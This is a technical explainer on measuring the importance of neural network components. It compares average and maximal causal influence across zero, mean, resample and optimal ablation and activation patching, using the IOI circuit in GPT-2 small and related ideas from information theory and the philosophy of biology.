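# Average Importance and Maximal Causal Influence of Neural Network Components

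## Components, ablation and activation patching

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network's internal parts produce its output. It often starts by finding the parts that matter for some behavior. The usual method is to disable or replace one part, run the network on a set of ordinary inputs, and average the change in the output. Suppose one part has no effect on 9,999 of 10,000 inputs but decides the output on the remaining one, where it moves an output score by 5 points. Its average effect is 0.0005. A second part that shifts the score by 0.01 on every input, but never changes an answer, would be ranked twenty times as important by this measure.

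That ranking is roughly accurate as a description of how the network ordinarily works, but badly wrong as a guide to what the network could do on a rare input. Using the largest effect instead of the average can overstate a component's importance, because forcing an extreme value into a component can wreck the output even if the network never uses the component that way.

### Inside a transformer

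Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in a way that interpretability researchers have widely adopted. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which does no processing itself. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers.

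Attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) write to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions by reading from the stream at some tokens and writing to it at another. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and their outputs are added together. An MLP is a small network that works on each position separately, and its units are the neurons. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model still used in much of this research, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in all.

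Because component outputs are added together in the residual stream, a researcher can replace one head's term in the sum with another. The effects of these replacements need not be additive, since every later layer takes the altered stream as input and may change its own output.

A component here is any part of the model that a researcher can intervene on, such as a neuron, an attention head, a layer, a direction in the residual stream, or a piece of a weight matrix. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) treats the model as a graph whose nodes are the components, with an edge wherever one node's output feeds directly into another. The choice of nodes determines how fine-grained the analysis is and how much compute it takes. If each neuron counts separately at each token position, a prompt of 1,024 tokens gives the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla 2.7 billion neuron nodes, and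 testing each one takes a separate run.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers prefer to study the features found by a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a feature, and on any one input most features have strength zero. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that changing one feature changes many neurons, each of which also takes part in many other features. Since features are designed to be inactive on most inputs, they are natural candidates for the part that acts once in 10,000 inputs.

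### Removing a signal and restoring it

Ablation means replacing a component's output with a value that carries no information about the current input. There are three common replacements:

- Zero ablation puts in zeros.
- Mean ablation puts in the component's average output over a reference set of inputs.
- Resample ablation puts in the component's output on some other input from a reference set.

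Ablation and activation patching can identify different components as important. Activation patching replaces a component's output on one input with its output on another, and is most useful when the researcher chooses the second input carefully. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The prompt is in English, states a fact about a location, and concerns a particular landmark. Ablating a component that handles any of these will damage the model's performance on the prompt. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation changes only the language.

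Activation patching takes three runs. The first uses a clean prompt, on which the behavior occurs, and the second uses a corrupted prompt, altered so that the answer should differ. The third repeats one of these runs but overwrites a single component's output with the value saved from the other. Noising puts a corrupted value into the clean run to see whether the behavior breaks, which tests whether the component is necessary. Denoising puts a clean value into the corrupted run to see whether the behavior returns, which tests whether the component is sufficient.

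Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests are not symmetric, using a toy network in which a component C depends on two earlier components, A and B.

| Toy network | Noising A alone | Denoising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | Behavior breaks | No effect, because B is still corrupted |
| C needs either A or B | No effect, because B is still clean | Behavior returns |

A researcher who only adds noise will miss both members of a redundant pair, and one who only restores activations will miss both members of a pair that must act together. The table also shows that a component can carry relevant information even when restoring it changes nothing, as A does in the first row. This contradicts *PatchLens* (2026), which presents these techniques to non-experts and explains that if patching one activation into the other run changes nothing, the relevant information "was encoded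 elsewhere".

A positive result also needs careful interpretation, because a late component's clean value already reflects clean versions of everything before it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using a head that copies "Nobel" forward and a neuron that recognizes the pair. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", even though the head was needed to produce the neuron's clean value.

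### Measuring the change in output

To call an effect large or small, a researcher needs a number for the output. The commonest is the logit difference, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. In a denoising experiment Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, rescale it as

(LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted),

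where LD is the logit difference in each run. A score of 0 means the patch restored nothing, and 1 means it restored the clean behavior in full.

Logit difference suits transformers because contributions to the residual stream affect logits almost linearly. Their effect on probabilities is not linear. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Logit difference also cancels out the effect of any component that raises both answers' logits equally. However, a patch that merely damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and so look like an improvement, which is a reason to check the two logits separately as well.

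KL divergence compares the original model's whole output distribution, P, with the altered model's, Q. It is the sum over all tokens t of P(t) · log(P(t)/Q(t)), which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Because it covers every token, it detects changes that comparing two chosen tokens would miss, but it also picks up a good deal of variation that may have nothing to do with the task.

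### One experiment, on a sentence with two names

The standard test case is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary", the name that has occurred only once. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, generated sentences of this form from 15 templates and ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 of them. The correct name's logit exceeded the other name's by 3.56 on average and was higher in 99.3% of cases. A later study of the same model and task, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), reports an accuracy of 79.7%. The two studies probably define success differently, since a third word can have a higher logit than both names.

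Four heads in layers 7 and 8, which Wang and colleagues call S-Inhibition heads (S for subject), attend from the end of the sentence to the second "John". The researchers hypothesized that these heads pass on a signal about which name to avoid, and that later heads, the Name Movers, then copy the other name into the output. They tested the first half of this hypothesis as follows.

1. They ran the original sentence and recorded the logit difference, 3.55 on average in this set of runs.
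2. They ran a version with the roles exchanged ("When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to") and saved the outputs of the four heads.
3. They ran the original sentence again, overwrote the four heads' outputs with the saved ones, and let all later layers recompute.
4. They read off the new logit difference, −3.16.

The model's output now favored "John" about as strongly as it had favored "Mary", although the input text was unchanged. The Name Mover heads attended to the first "John" instead and copied it.

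Other donor sentences separated two things the signal might contain: which name is the repeated one, and where in the sentence it first stood.

| Identity of the repeated name in the donor | Same position as in the original | Positions swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Same name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Wang and colleagues found that the sum 2.31 × position + 0.99 × identity fits these figures with a mean error of 7% of the baseline. Position is 1 when it matches the original and −1 when swapped; identity is 1 for the same name, 0 for a random one and −1 for the other name. Position therefore has more than twice the weight of identity. Patching these four heads lowers the logit difference by anywhere from 1.1 to 6.7 units, depending on the donor sentence, so no single number can summarize how much they matter. Because the experiment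 replaced all four together, it does not show how much any one of them does alone.

### Circuits and faithfulness

A circuit is a subset of components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular task. Wang and colleagues built theirs by working backward from the logits with path patching, a variant of activation patching in which the altered output reaches only chosen later components. Their circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. In the main chain, some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, the S-Inhibition heads move this information to the end of the sentence, and the Name Movers copy "Mary". Two further heads lower the logit of the correct answer. Zhang and Nanda detected one of these two when they scored a denoising experiment by logit difference, but not when they scored it by probability. In their corrupted runs the correct name had an average probability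 of only 0.03, so a harmful head could hardly lower it.

To test whether a circuit accounts for a behavior, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure its faithfulness, meaning how closely the output matches the full model's. For IOI, the ablated outputs were replaced with their means over sentences that keep the grammar but use three unrelated names, so that no name repeats. The circuit alone had an average logit difference 0.46 below the full model's 3.56. This 13% shortfall is why the circuit is usually described as 87% faithful.

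For this figure, "everything outside the circuit" meant only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running, and when they knocked out all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. The figure is also a score for 26 heads together, so it doesn't show how important any one of them is. Some heads changed the logit difference by little more than 1% of its original value, even in tests designed to bring out their contribution.

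### The choices inside "this component matters"

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six decisions involved in any ablation experiment on a circuit, plus a seventh, the choice of outcome measure. The paper compares seven earlier studies, no two of which made all six decisions the same way. Four questions matter most for ranking components.

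The components that activation patching identifies can depend on which inputs the researcher uses. On IOI, Zhang and Nanda found one of the three Name Movers when they corrupted the second "John". When they instead replaced the first mention of each name, they found all three but no longer found the S-Inhibition heads.

The effect of an ablation depends on the value that replaces the component's output. Replacing the output with zeros also removes whatever the component contributes on every input, such as the information that a name should come next. Replacing it with its mean over similar sentences preserves that contribution. Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of replacement helps define the task a circuit has to perform.

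If patching one head moves the logit difference by 0.5, that figure was measured with the other heads unchanged. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that patching one place at a time generally cannot reveal whether the effect would still be 0.5 if an earlier head changed. The paper then tests this on the IOI circuit by holding a Name Mover's output fixed and changing an S-Inhibition head that feeds into it. In the median run, this shifted the Name Mover's contribution by 2.62% of the usual amount, so the single-head figure changed little in that case. Kadu and colleagues call this result exploratory, and it covers one kind of connection in one small model.

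Finally, the results depend on whether researchers average the effects or take the largest. Kramár and colleagues define a component's contribution as its expected effect over pairs of prompts, so a component that rarely has an effect scores lower. They take the absolute value only after averaging, so effects in opposite directions also cancel. Averaging causes the same problem for whole circuits. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit matches the full model on average but not on many individual prompts, with a few outliers scoring in the tens of thousands of percent. Those outliers show that maxima can mislead too. The score divides by the full model's logit difference, so a trivial discrepancy becomes an enormous percentage on a prompt where the model barely prefers one name over the other.

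## Average importance and maximal influence as measures

Averages and maxima both start from the same measurement: the change in output when a researcher intervenes on one input. Write f(x) for the output on input x, for instance a logit difference, and f(x; S = v) for the output after the researcher overwrites a set of components S with values v. The size of the effect is

Δ(x, S, v) = |f(x; S = v) − f(x)|.

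S may contain one component or several. Average importance is the expected size of the effect over a distribution D of typical inputs:

average importance of S = E[Δ(x, S, v)], with x drawn from D.

The ablation method determines v. Resample ablation draws v at random, so the expectation is also taken over that draw. A high percentile describes the upper tail of the distribution of these effects. For example, the 99th percentile is the smallest number q such that Δ is at most q in at least 99% of cases.

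Maximal influence leaves out probabilities altogether:

maximal influence = max Δ(x, S, v) over all combinations (x, S, v) in A.

The allowed set A consists of the inputs, groups of components and replacement values that the researcher permits. To score one component, the researcher restricts A to interventions on that component alone. If A also contains groups, the maximum may be the influence of a whole group and reveal little about any single member.

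### A frequent small effect and a rare large one

For example, a model's output score might be 0.2a + 20b. Component a is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Component b is independent of a, and is 1 on one input in 10,000 and 0 on the rest.

Zero-ablating component a changes the score by 0.2 on every input, so its mean and maximum effects are both 0.2. Zero-ablating component b lowers the score by 20 points on one input out of 10,000 and has no effect on the rest, so its mean effect is 20/10,000 = 0.002 and its maximum effect is 20. Component a is therefore 100 times as important as b when measured by the mean, but only 1/100 as important when measured by the maximum.

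| Summary of the zero-ablation effects | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Mean change, absolute value taken after averaging | 0 | 0.002 |
| Mean absolute change | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.2 | 0 |
| Root mean square | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Maximum | 0.2 | 20 |

The first row follows the convention of Kramár and colleagues, under which a scores zero although it alters every output. The percentile row shows that even a very high percentile can miss a rare effect. The 99.99th percentile of b is zero, so a researcher would have to know roughly how rare b's effect is before choosing a percentile that catches it.

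The tie in the fourth row comes from squaring, which gives large effects more weight. Using variance gives almost the same tie. In *Quantifying Causal Influences*, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013) discuss dividing the variance contributed by one term by the total variance of the outcome. They accept this ratio as the share of the variance due to that cause if the system is linear and the causes are independent. Here a and b would each get about half. They say this interpretation is wrong when effects are nonlinear or causes are correlated, and both conditions are common in neural networks.

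All of these figures assume that the researcher knows the true frequencies. In practice, the researcher has to estimate them from a sample, and 1,000 inputs have a 90% chance of including no case where b is on. The estimated mean and maximum would then both be zero. If the sample contained one such case, the estimated mean would be 0.02, ten times too high. It takes about 30,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing b act even once, so taking the maximum over a test set can still miss rare components.

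### Why a maximum needs an allowed set

The maximum of 20 for b holds only for zero ablation. If the researcher may also set b to 10, the score jumps by 200 on any input where b was 0, although the network is the same. The maxima for both components depend on which interventions the researcher allows.

| Allowed set | Maximum for a | Maximum for b |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation, on inputs where b is off | 0.2 | 0 |
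| Zero ablation, on all inputs | 0.2 | 20 |
| Any value the component takes on ordinary inputs | 0.4 | 20 |
| As above, but b may be anything from 0 to 10 | 0.4 | 200 |
| As above, and a may be anything from −1,000 to 1,000 | 200.2 | 200 |

In the last row, a is ahead again. With no limits on the values, both maxima are infinite, because a large enough value can make either term arbitrarily large. The statement "This component can change the score by 200" is therefore incomplete without the limits used, and a ranking by maximal influence can reflect the researcher's choice of limits as much as the components themselves.

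In the third row's example, setting b to 1 on every input raises the score by 20 on all but one input in 10,000, an average change of 19.998. The value 1 is within b's natural range. The average importance of b was tiny because b was already zero on almost every input, so zero ablation rarely changed it. One can therefore average over inputs and still search for the most effective value, as researchers do in steering experiments when they try several strengths of a vector on a fixed set of prompts.

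### Mutual information and channel capacity

Statisticians and information theorists have a version of this choice that does not depend on the units of the output. Mutual information measures how much knowing a cause X tells an observer about an effect Y. One way to write it is as an average of KL divergences:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x) · D(P(Y|x) ‖ P(Y)).

For each value x of the cause, D measures how much the distribution of Y given x differs from the overall distribution of Y, and p(x) is how often x occurs. The result is in bits when the logarithms are base 2.

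Suppose a switch is on 0.1% of the time and a lamp always matches it. When the switch is on, the lamp is certain to be on, compared with a 0.1% chance overall, so the divergence is log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits. When the switch is off, the divergence is 0.0014 bits. The average is 0.001 × 9.97 + 0.999 × 0.0014, or about 0.011 bits. It is low almost entirely because the switch is rarely on.

Channel capacity is the largest mutual information you can get by changing how often each value of X occurs while keeping the rule that connects X to Y fixed. For the switch, the maximum is 1 bit, reached when it is on half the time. This is nearly 90 times the mutual information at the switch's original frequency.

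Janzing and colleagues describe mutual information as the factual influence of a cause and capacity as its potential influence. Gao, Kannan and colleagues (2016), in *Conditional Dependence via Shannon Capacity*, use the same terms and illustrate them with a hypothetical city in which smoking always leads to lung cancer but hardly anyone smokes. The factual influence of smoking on cancer there is small and its potential influence is very high. They also give an equivalent formula for capacity:

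C = min over q of max over x of D(P(Y|x) ‖ q).

Here q is a single reference distribution, chosen to make the largest divergence from it, among the distributions the cause can produce, as small as possible. Capacity is that largest divergence, so it is a maximum over x rather than an average. For the switch, q gives on and off equal probability, and each setting has a divergence of 1 bit from q.

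Capacity, however, differs from maximal influence by more than a choice of units. In the 0.2a + 20b model, each component has two values and both can be recovered exactly from the score, so both capacities are 1 bit, even though switching a moves the score by 0.4 and switching b moves it by 20. Gao and colleagues want a measure that stays the same when the variables are rescaled. The drawback is that capacity measures how many outcomes can be distinguished and, without noise, doesn't depend on their size.

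### The case for each

Janzing and colleagues prefer mutual information to capacity for two reasons. First, it better reflects how much the frequently observed changes in X influence Y. Second, capacity also depends on the effects of values of X that rarely or never occur, and these effects are hard to estimate from sparse data. In a thousand records, the switch would be on about once, and the estimate of capacity would depend heavily on that one record.

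Their own measure extends mutual information to systems with many causes. They cut the causal arrow from X to Y and replace the input to Y with an independent copy of X that has the same distribution. The strength of the arrow is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of all the variables before the cut and the one after it. In one of their examples, older people seek a vaccine more often but benefit from it less. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection means giving out the same number of doses at random. With recorded data, a researcher can imitate the cut by shuffling the values of X among the cases, which is very close to resample ablation.

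Under this measure, a group of arrows can also be strong when each arrow alone has zero strength. This happens in a majority vote among three identical copies of a fair coin flip. Replacing one copy with an independent flip never changes the vote, because the other two agree, but replacing two with independent flips changes it a quarter of the time. Researchers who stay close to normal frequencies therefore still need to say which groups of components they disturbed.

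Gao and colleagues defend capacity with an example from cell biology. A gene may be in a particular state in only a few cells in a dataset, yet that state may matter biologically or become common under other conditions. The 0.2a + 20b model shows how much average importance can depend on the inputs used. If b were on for 1% of inputs instead of 0.01%, its average importance would rise to 0.2, the same as a's, and at any higher frequency b's would be higher. The network would be unchanged, and b's maximum under zero ablation would still be 20.

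They also set out five axioms for a measure of potential influence:

- Influence is zero exactly when the distribution of the effect is the same for every value of the cause.
- In a chain from X to Y to Z, the influence of X on Z is no greater than that of X on Y or of Y on Z.
- The influence of two separate links, taken together, is the sum of their influences.
- Influence depends only on the range of effect distributions that varying the cause can produce, and it cannot fall when that range grows.
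- For a given set of outcomes, influence is greatest exactly when some value of the cause can bring about each outcome.

Gao and colleagues prove that capacity satisfies all five. An earlier proposal does not. It computes mutual information as if all values of the cause were equally common. Suppose someone relabels the switch so that "off" becomes nine separate settings, all with the same result. "On" is then one of ten settings treated as equally likely, so the earlier proposal's score falls from 1 bit to 0.47, while the capacity remains 1 bit.

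The axioms are more useful for choosing among measures of potential influence than for persuading anyone who wants to measure factual influence. Gao and colleagues assume from the start that the measure depends only on how Y responds to X, and never on how often X takes each value, which rules out ordinary mutual information. They acknowledge that either kind of influence may be preferable depending on the setting.

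The objection about sparse data has less force for neural networks than for cells or patients. A researcher who wants to know what happens when a neuron takes a rare value can set the neuron to that value and run the network as often as needed. It is still difficult to find an input that produces the value without this intervention. The objection does apply to Gao and colleagues, who work from recorded data. They prove that their estimator of capacity converges on the right answer if the best distribution for the cause never exceeds some fixed multiple of the observed one. For the switch, that multiple is 500, since the best frequency is 50% and the observed one is 0.1%. No multiple is large enough for a value that never occurs in the data, so the proof does not cover that case.

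Capacity also needs an allowed set. Gao and colleagues note that when X can be any real number, capacity is not finite without some further constraint, and they propose a limit on the average squared size of X, taken from the data. This limit permits values far outside component b's natural range if they are rare enough. Component b is 1 on one input in 10,000, so its average square is 0.0001. A component that reached 10 on one input in a million would have the same average square. A researcher who wants to exclude such values has to cap each value separately.

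### Empowerment

Researchers on artificial agents have turned capacity into a measure of how many options an agent has, which they call empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce it by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes even with no bottle to open, because the corkscrew adds to what they could do. Formally, empowerment is the capacity of the channel from the agent's action A at one time to its sensor reading S at the next:

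empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S).

The maximum covers every way the agent could choose its actions, regardless of how it usually acts. The actions count as interventions, so a mere correlation between action and sensor does not contribute. Salge and colleagues stress that empowerment concerns what the agent could do, even if it never does it.

In a world without randomness, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of sensor states the agent can reach. One standard test is a grid maze in which the agent senses its own position and can move in four directions or stay put. With no walls nearby, it can reach 5 squares in one step, or 2.32 bits. In two steps it has 25 sequences of moves, but many end on the same square, so it can reach only 13 squares, or 3.70 bits. At a dead end, it can reach 2 squares in one step, or 1 bit. Each figure depends on the permitted actions and the number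 of steps the researcher chooses.

An action missing from that list can go unnoticed. The usual method for computing capacity, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, starts from some distribution over actions and repeatedly shifts probability toward the more informative ones. As Salge and colleagues point out, the algorithm can never raise a probability that starts at zero. Any action the researcher omits at the start is therefore excluded from the final maximum.

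Empowerment also depends on whether the agent knows its situation when it acts. For example, pressing a button might turn a light on in half of all rooms and off in the other half, and not pressing it might do the reverse. An agent has 1 bit of empowerment over the light if it can tell the two kinds of room apart, and zero if it cannot. Janzing and colleagues use an example with the same logical structure to reject the average causal effect, which is the difference between the mean outcomes under two settings of a cause. In the button example, that difference is zero even though the button changes the outcome in every room. Likewise, a network component's maximal influence can be much smaller when one fixed value must be applied to all inputs than when the value can vary with the input, so a description of the allowed set has to specify which is permitted.

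### Actual and potential difference makers

Philosophers of biology have had a similar debate about genes. A trait depends on genes, but equally on enzymes and much else in the cell, and supporters of the causal parity thesis see no principled reason to single out genes as the cause. Waters (2007), in *Causes that Make a Difference*, argues that there is such a reason. In the summary of his definition in Fagan (2013), *Genes and Development*, X is the actual difference maker for Y in a population if X causes Y, Y actually varies in the population, the relation holds across the values that other variables actually take there, and the variation in X fully accounts for the variation in Y. A cause that does not vary in the population is only a potential difference maker.

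The test for the last condition is to imagine giving every individual the value of X that one of them already has, and check whether the differences in Y disappear. This amounts to ablating a component by replacing its value on every input with its value from a single donor input. Waters also has a weaker category for causes that account for only part of the variation. In the 0.2a + 20b model, b is an actual difference maker of this weaker kind across 10,000 inputs that include the rare one, but only a potential difference maker across the other 9,999.

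Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, objects that this makes the distinction depend partly on the investigator's choice. In a laboratory population of fruit flies, one gene may be the only cause of eye color that varies, so it is the actual difference maker. Lacking a certain protein would also change eye color, but every fly in that population has it. Northcott accepts that which cause made the difference is a matter of fact once the population is fixed, but choosing the population also determines which values of the causes count. A researcher who chooses a test set for a network makes the same kind of choice.

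A cause may not even need to vary to have the role that biologists care about. Weber (2017), in *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology*, cites red blood cell precursors that make only one protein, hemoglobin. With only one protein, there is no variation in genetic sequence, so the sequence is not an actual difference maker in these cells. Yet biologists describe its role in the same terms as in other cells. Waters could reply that they do so only because most cells make more than one protein. Even so, a measure based on actual variation gives the sequence no importance, although the cells could not make hemoglobin without it.

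*Measuring Causal Specificity* (Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues, 2015) made the debate quantitative. It proposed measuring how finely a cause controls its effect by the mutual information between interventions on the cause and the resulting effect. The paper shows that this measure is well defined only given a probability distribution over the states of the cause. One of its examples is the fruit fly gene DSCAM, whose transcripts the cell can splice (cut and join) in 38,016 ways. Among the neurons of one fly's brain, splicing scores 15.2 bits and DNA scores 0, because the neurons share the same DNA.

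The figure of 15.2 bits is log₂ 38,016, the capacity of the splicing mechanism over 38,016 variants. Weber points out in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?* that this is not really a measure of actual variation. The calculation treats all the variants as equally common, which is unlikely in any real population. The comparison is therefore between the potential influence of splicing and the actual influence of DNA.

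Weber also rejects the opposite extreme of counting every physically possible change. If changing the genetic code after every step in the assembly of a protein counted, the machinery that reads the code would control the protein as finely as the gene does. Weber would therefore count only biologically normal interventions. These are changes, such as a point mutation, that natural processes could produce with non-negligible probability and that leave the rest of the organism working normally. The philosopher David Lewis put a similar limit in an earlier definition of causal influence, which considers only "not-too-distant alterations" of the cause.

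A similar rule for a neural network could limit the allowed set to values that a component could reach on some plausible input while the rest of the network works as usual. This would exclude setting b to 10. Whether it would exclude setting b to 1 depends on whether one chance in 10,000 is negligible, and the answer may differ between someone describing ordinary use and someone defending against an attacker who will look for that one input. Weber reports that Griffiths and colleagues also require any such rule to apply equally strictly to all the causes being compared. The last row of the earlier table, where a had a range of 1,000 and b a range of 10, breaks that requirement.

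Fagan describes an experiment that shows that the choice of combinations matters as much as the choice of values. In 2006, researchers at Kyoto University looked for factors that turn mouse skin cells into stem cells. Using all 24 candidates together worked, but no candidate worked alone. When the researchers left out one candidate at a time, the process failed in ten cases, so those ten candidates appeared necessary. They then combined only those ten, which worked better than all 24, and again left out one at a time. This time only four proved essential, so the other six were necessary in the larger group but not in the smaller one.

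## How the replacement value changes which components appear important

A component's average importance can change with the value that replaces its output, even when the inputs and the outcome measure stay the same. The 0.2a + 20b model, in which b is 1 on one input in 10,000 and otherwise 0, is a small example.

| Replacement value | Average change for a | Average change for b |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.2 | 0.002 |
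| Mean over typical inputs | 0.2 | 0.004 |
| Value from a random input | 0.2 | 0.004 |
| Always 1 | 0.2 | 19.998 |

Mean ablation gives b twice the importance score that zero ablation does. The mean of b is 0.0001. On the one input where b was on, replacing b with its mean lowers the output score by almost 20. On each of the other 9,999 inputs, b was off, so the slightly positive replacement raises the output score by 0.002. Together, these small increases contribute as much to the average as the one large decrease, so half of b's importance under mean ablation comes from a signal that the researcher added.

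### What each method removes and what it adds

Zero ablation removes even the constant part of a component's output, and for some components it may also add a false signal. An SAE feature is zero on most inputs, so later layers often receive that value. But an attention head almost never outputs a vector of zeros, so forcing it to do so can give later layers a residual stream unlike any they received in training.

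Mean ablation keeps the constant part of a component's output. Miller and colleagues consider mean and resample ablation more principled than ablation with zeros or random noise, partly because both stay closer to the model's usual activations. However, the mean can still be a value that the component never produces, such as 0.0001 for b.

Resample ablation uses a value that the component produced on a different input, so the value is normal in itself. However, it carries specific information about the other input, which may contradict what other components carry about the current input.

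*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) divides the damage from any replacement into deletion, the loss of information about the current input, and spoofing, the insertion of false information. A spoofed model may treat the input as a different one, or it may receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training, which can make its later activations incoherent.

A classifier that relies on a single component to tell two inputs apart illustrates the difference. If that component's information disappeared, a sensible classifier would give each label a probability of 50%. The KL divergence from its original, fully confident answer would be log 2, or about 0.69. If a researcher instead puts in the component's value from the other input, the classifier is certain of the wrong label, and the divergence is infinite rather than the 0.69 that reflects the lost information.

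### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson want to measure only the effect of deleting a component's information. They call a method a total ablation if the replacement value is independent of the current input, as in zero, mean and resample ablation. Adding noise to the original value or taking a value from a closely matched prompt is not total ablation, because the replacement still depends on the input. All total ablations delete the same information, so if one does more damage than another, Li and Janson attribute the excess to spoofing.

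Their own method replaces the component with whichever constant does the least damage on average. For any constant v, let

g(v) = E[KL(original output on X ‖ output on X with the component set to v)],

where X is drawn from the inputs for the task. The optimal constant v* is the value that minimizes g, and the component's importance is g(v*), which Li and Janson call its ablation loss gap.

No other total ablation can have a smaller gap. Another method may draw its replacement at random, as resample ablation does, but the draw cannot depend on the input. The expected loss for each value v that it might draw is g(v), so its overall expected loss is the average of g(v) over the draws. That average cannot be lower than the smallest value of g, which is g(v*), so the gap cannot be smaller either.

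There is no formula for v* in a real network, so Li and Janson search for it by gradient descent. They start from the component's mean over the task's inputs, run a small batch of prompts with that constant in place, and adjust the constant to reduce the divergence. They repeat this with more batches, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The search may stop short of the true minimum, in which case it overstates the optimal gap.

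The search is unnecessary if the output is linear in the component, with a slope that is independent of the component's value, and the loss is squared error, because the best constant is then the mean. Mean ablation is therefore a reasonable approximation where later layers respond almost linearly, but can be a poor one elsewhere.

Optimal ablation does not remove all spoofing. Some components normally carry strong, exact information, and every value they could take may point later layers toward some particular input, in which case no constant can represent uncertainty.

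### Single components and circuits

Li and Janson tested the method on the IOI task, scoring all 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small one at a time. Their benchmark used matched prompts, which keep the same sentence but replace the names with random new ones. They consider this the best earlier method for tasks where researchers can construct such pairs.

| Replacement | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
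|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Matched prompt | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |

By Li and Janson's argument, spoofing causes at least 89% of the median component's apparent importance under zero ablation, and at least 67% under mean ablation. The replacement value also changes how the components rank. Zero ablation agrees only moderately with the matched-prompt ranking, and optimal ablation agrees with it best. However, the bottom row shows a disagreement between optimal ablation and matched prompts. Their gaps are almost equal for the median component, but the average gap is more than eight times as large with matched prompts, so the two methods must differ sharply on some of the other components.

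Even mean ablation required choosing which outputs to average. Li and Janson averaged over 20,000 prompts, separately at each token position. The prompts vary in length, so at the last position of the longest prompt, the average would have come from that prompt alone and identified it. They avoided this by averaging together all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" treats GPT-2 small as a graph with 32,491 edges and looks for small sets of edges, called circuits, that reproduce the full model's output when everything else is ablated. Testing one edge at a time would be impractical because the constants that replace the ablated edges would have to be refitted at every step, so the constants and the choice of edges were trained together. At 1,000 edges, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a loss gap 32% lower than the best under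 ablation with matched prompts, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resample ablation.

The IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues assembled by hand looks better under optimal ablation, where the best circuit of the same size has a loss gap only 29% lower. Under the other ablation methods, automated searches found circuits with fewer edges than the manual one and loss gaps 84% to 85% lower. Li and Janson take this as evidence that spoofing distorted the scores under those methods, since the manual circuit came from a detailed study of how the model works and probably contains the right components.

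That inference is plausible but not conclusive. Training chooses constants that help the circuit succeed, so a low gap shows that those edges can do the task with some set of constants. The full model may ordinarily do it another way. Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may bring out mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task. They think a model is unlikely to have many such dormant mechanisms for a complex task, because the redundancy would waste capacity, but they did not test this.

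The replacement value also matters in restoration experiments. To find where a model stores a fact such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, earlier researchers added random noise to the tokens naming the subject, then restored the original outputs of a few layers and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned. Li and Janson repeated this in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the same model, but replaced the subject tokens with a trained constant. The recovery was concentrated in fewer layers with the constant than with noise. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the probability with the constant, while no window of five attention layers at that token recovered more than 20.2% with noise. For windows centered on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise.

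### When the methods disagree

In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that setting a unit in an image classifier to its mean activation damaged performance more than setting it to zero, so they used zero in all their ablation experiments. In Li and Janson's averages for GPT-2 small, zero does more damage than the mean. One likely reason for the difference is that the units in the 2018 networks were ReLUs, which output zero whenever their input is negative. Zero is therefore an ordinary value for these units, while the mean makes a unit's feature seem weakly present in every image. The same thing happened to component b in the opening table.

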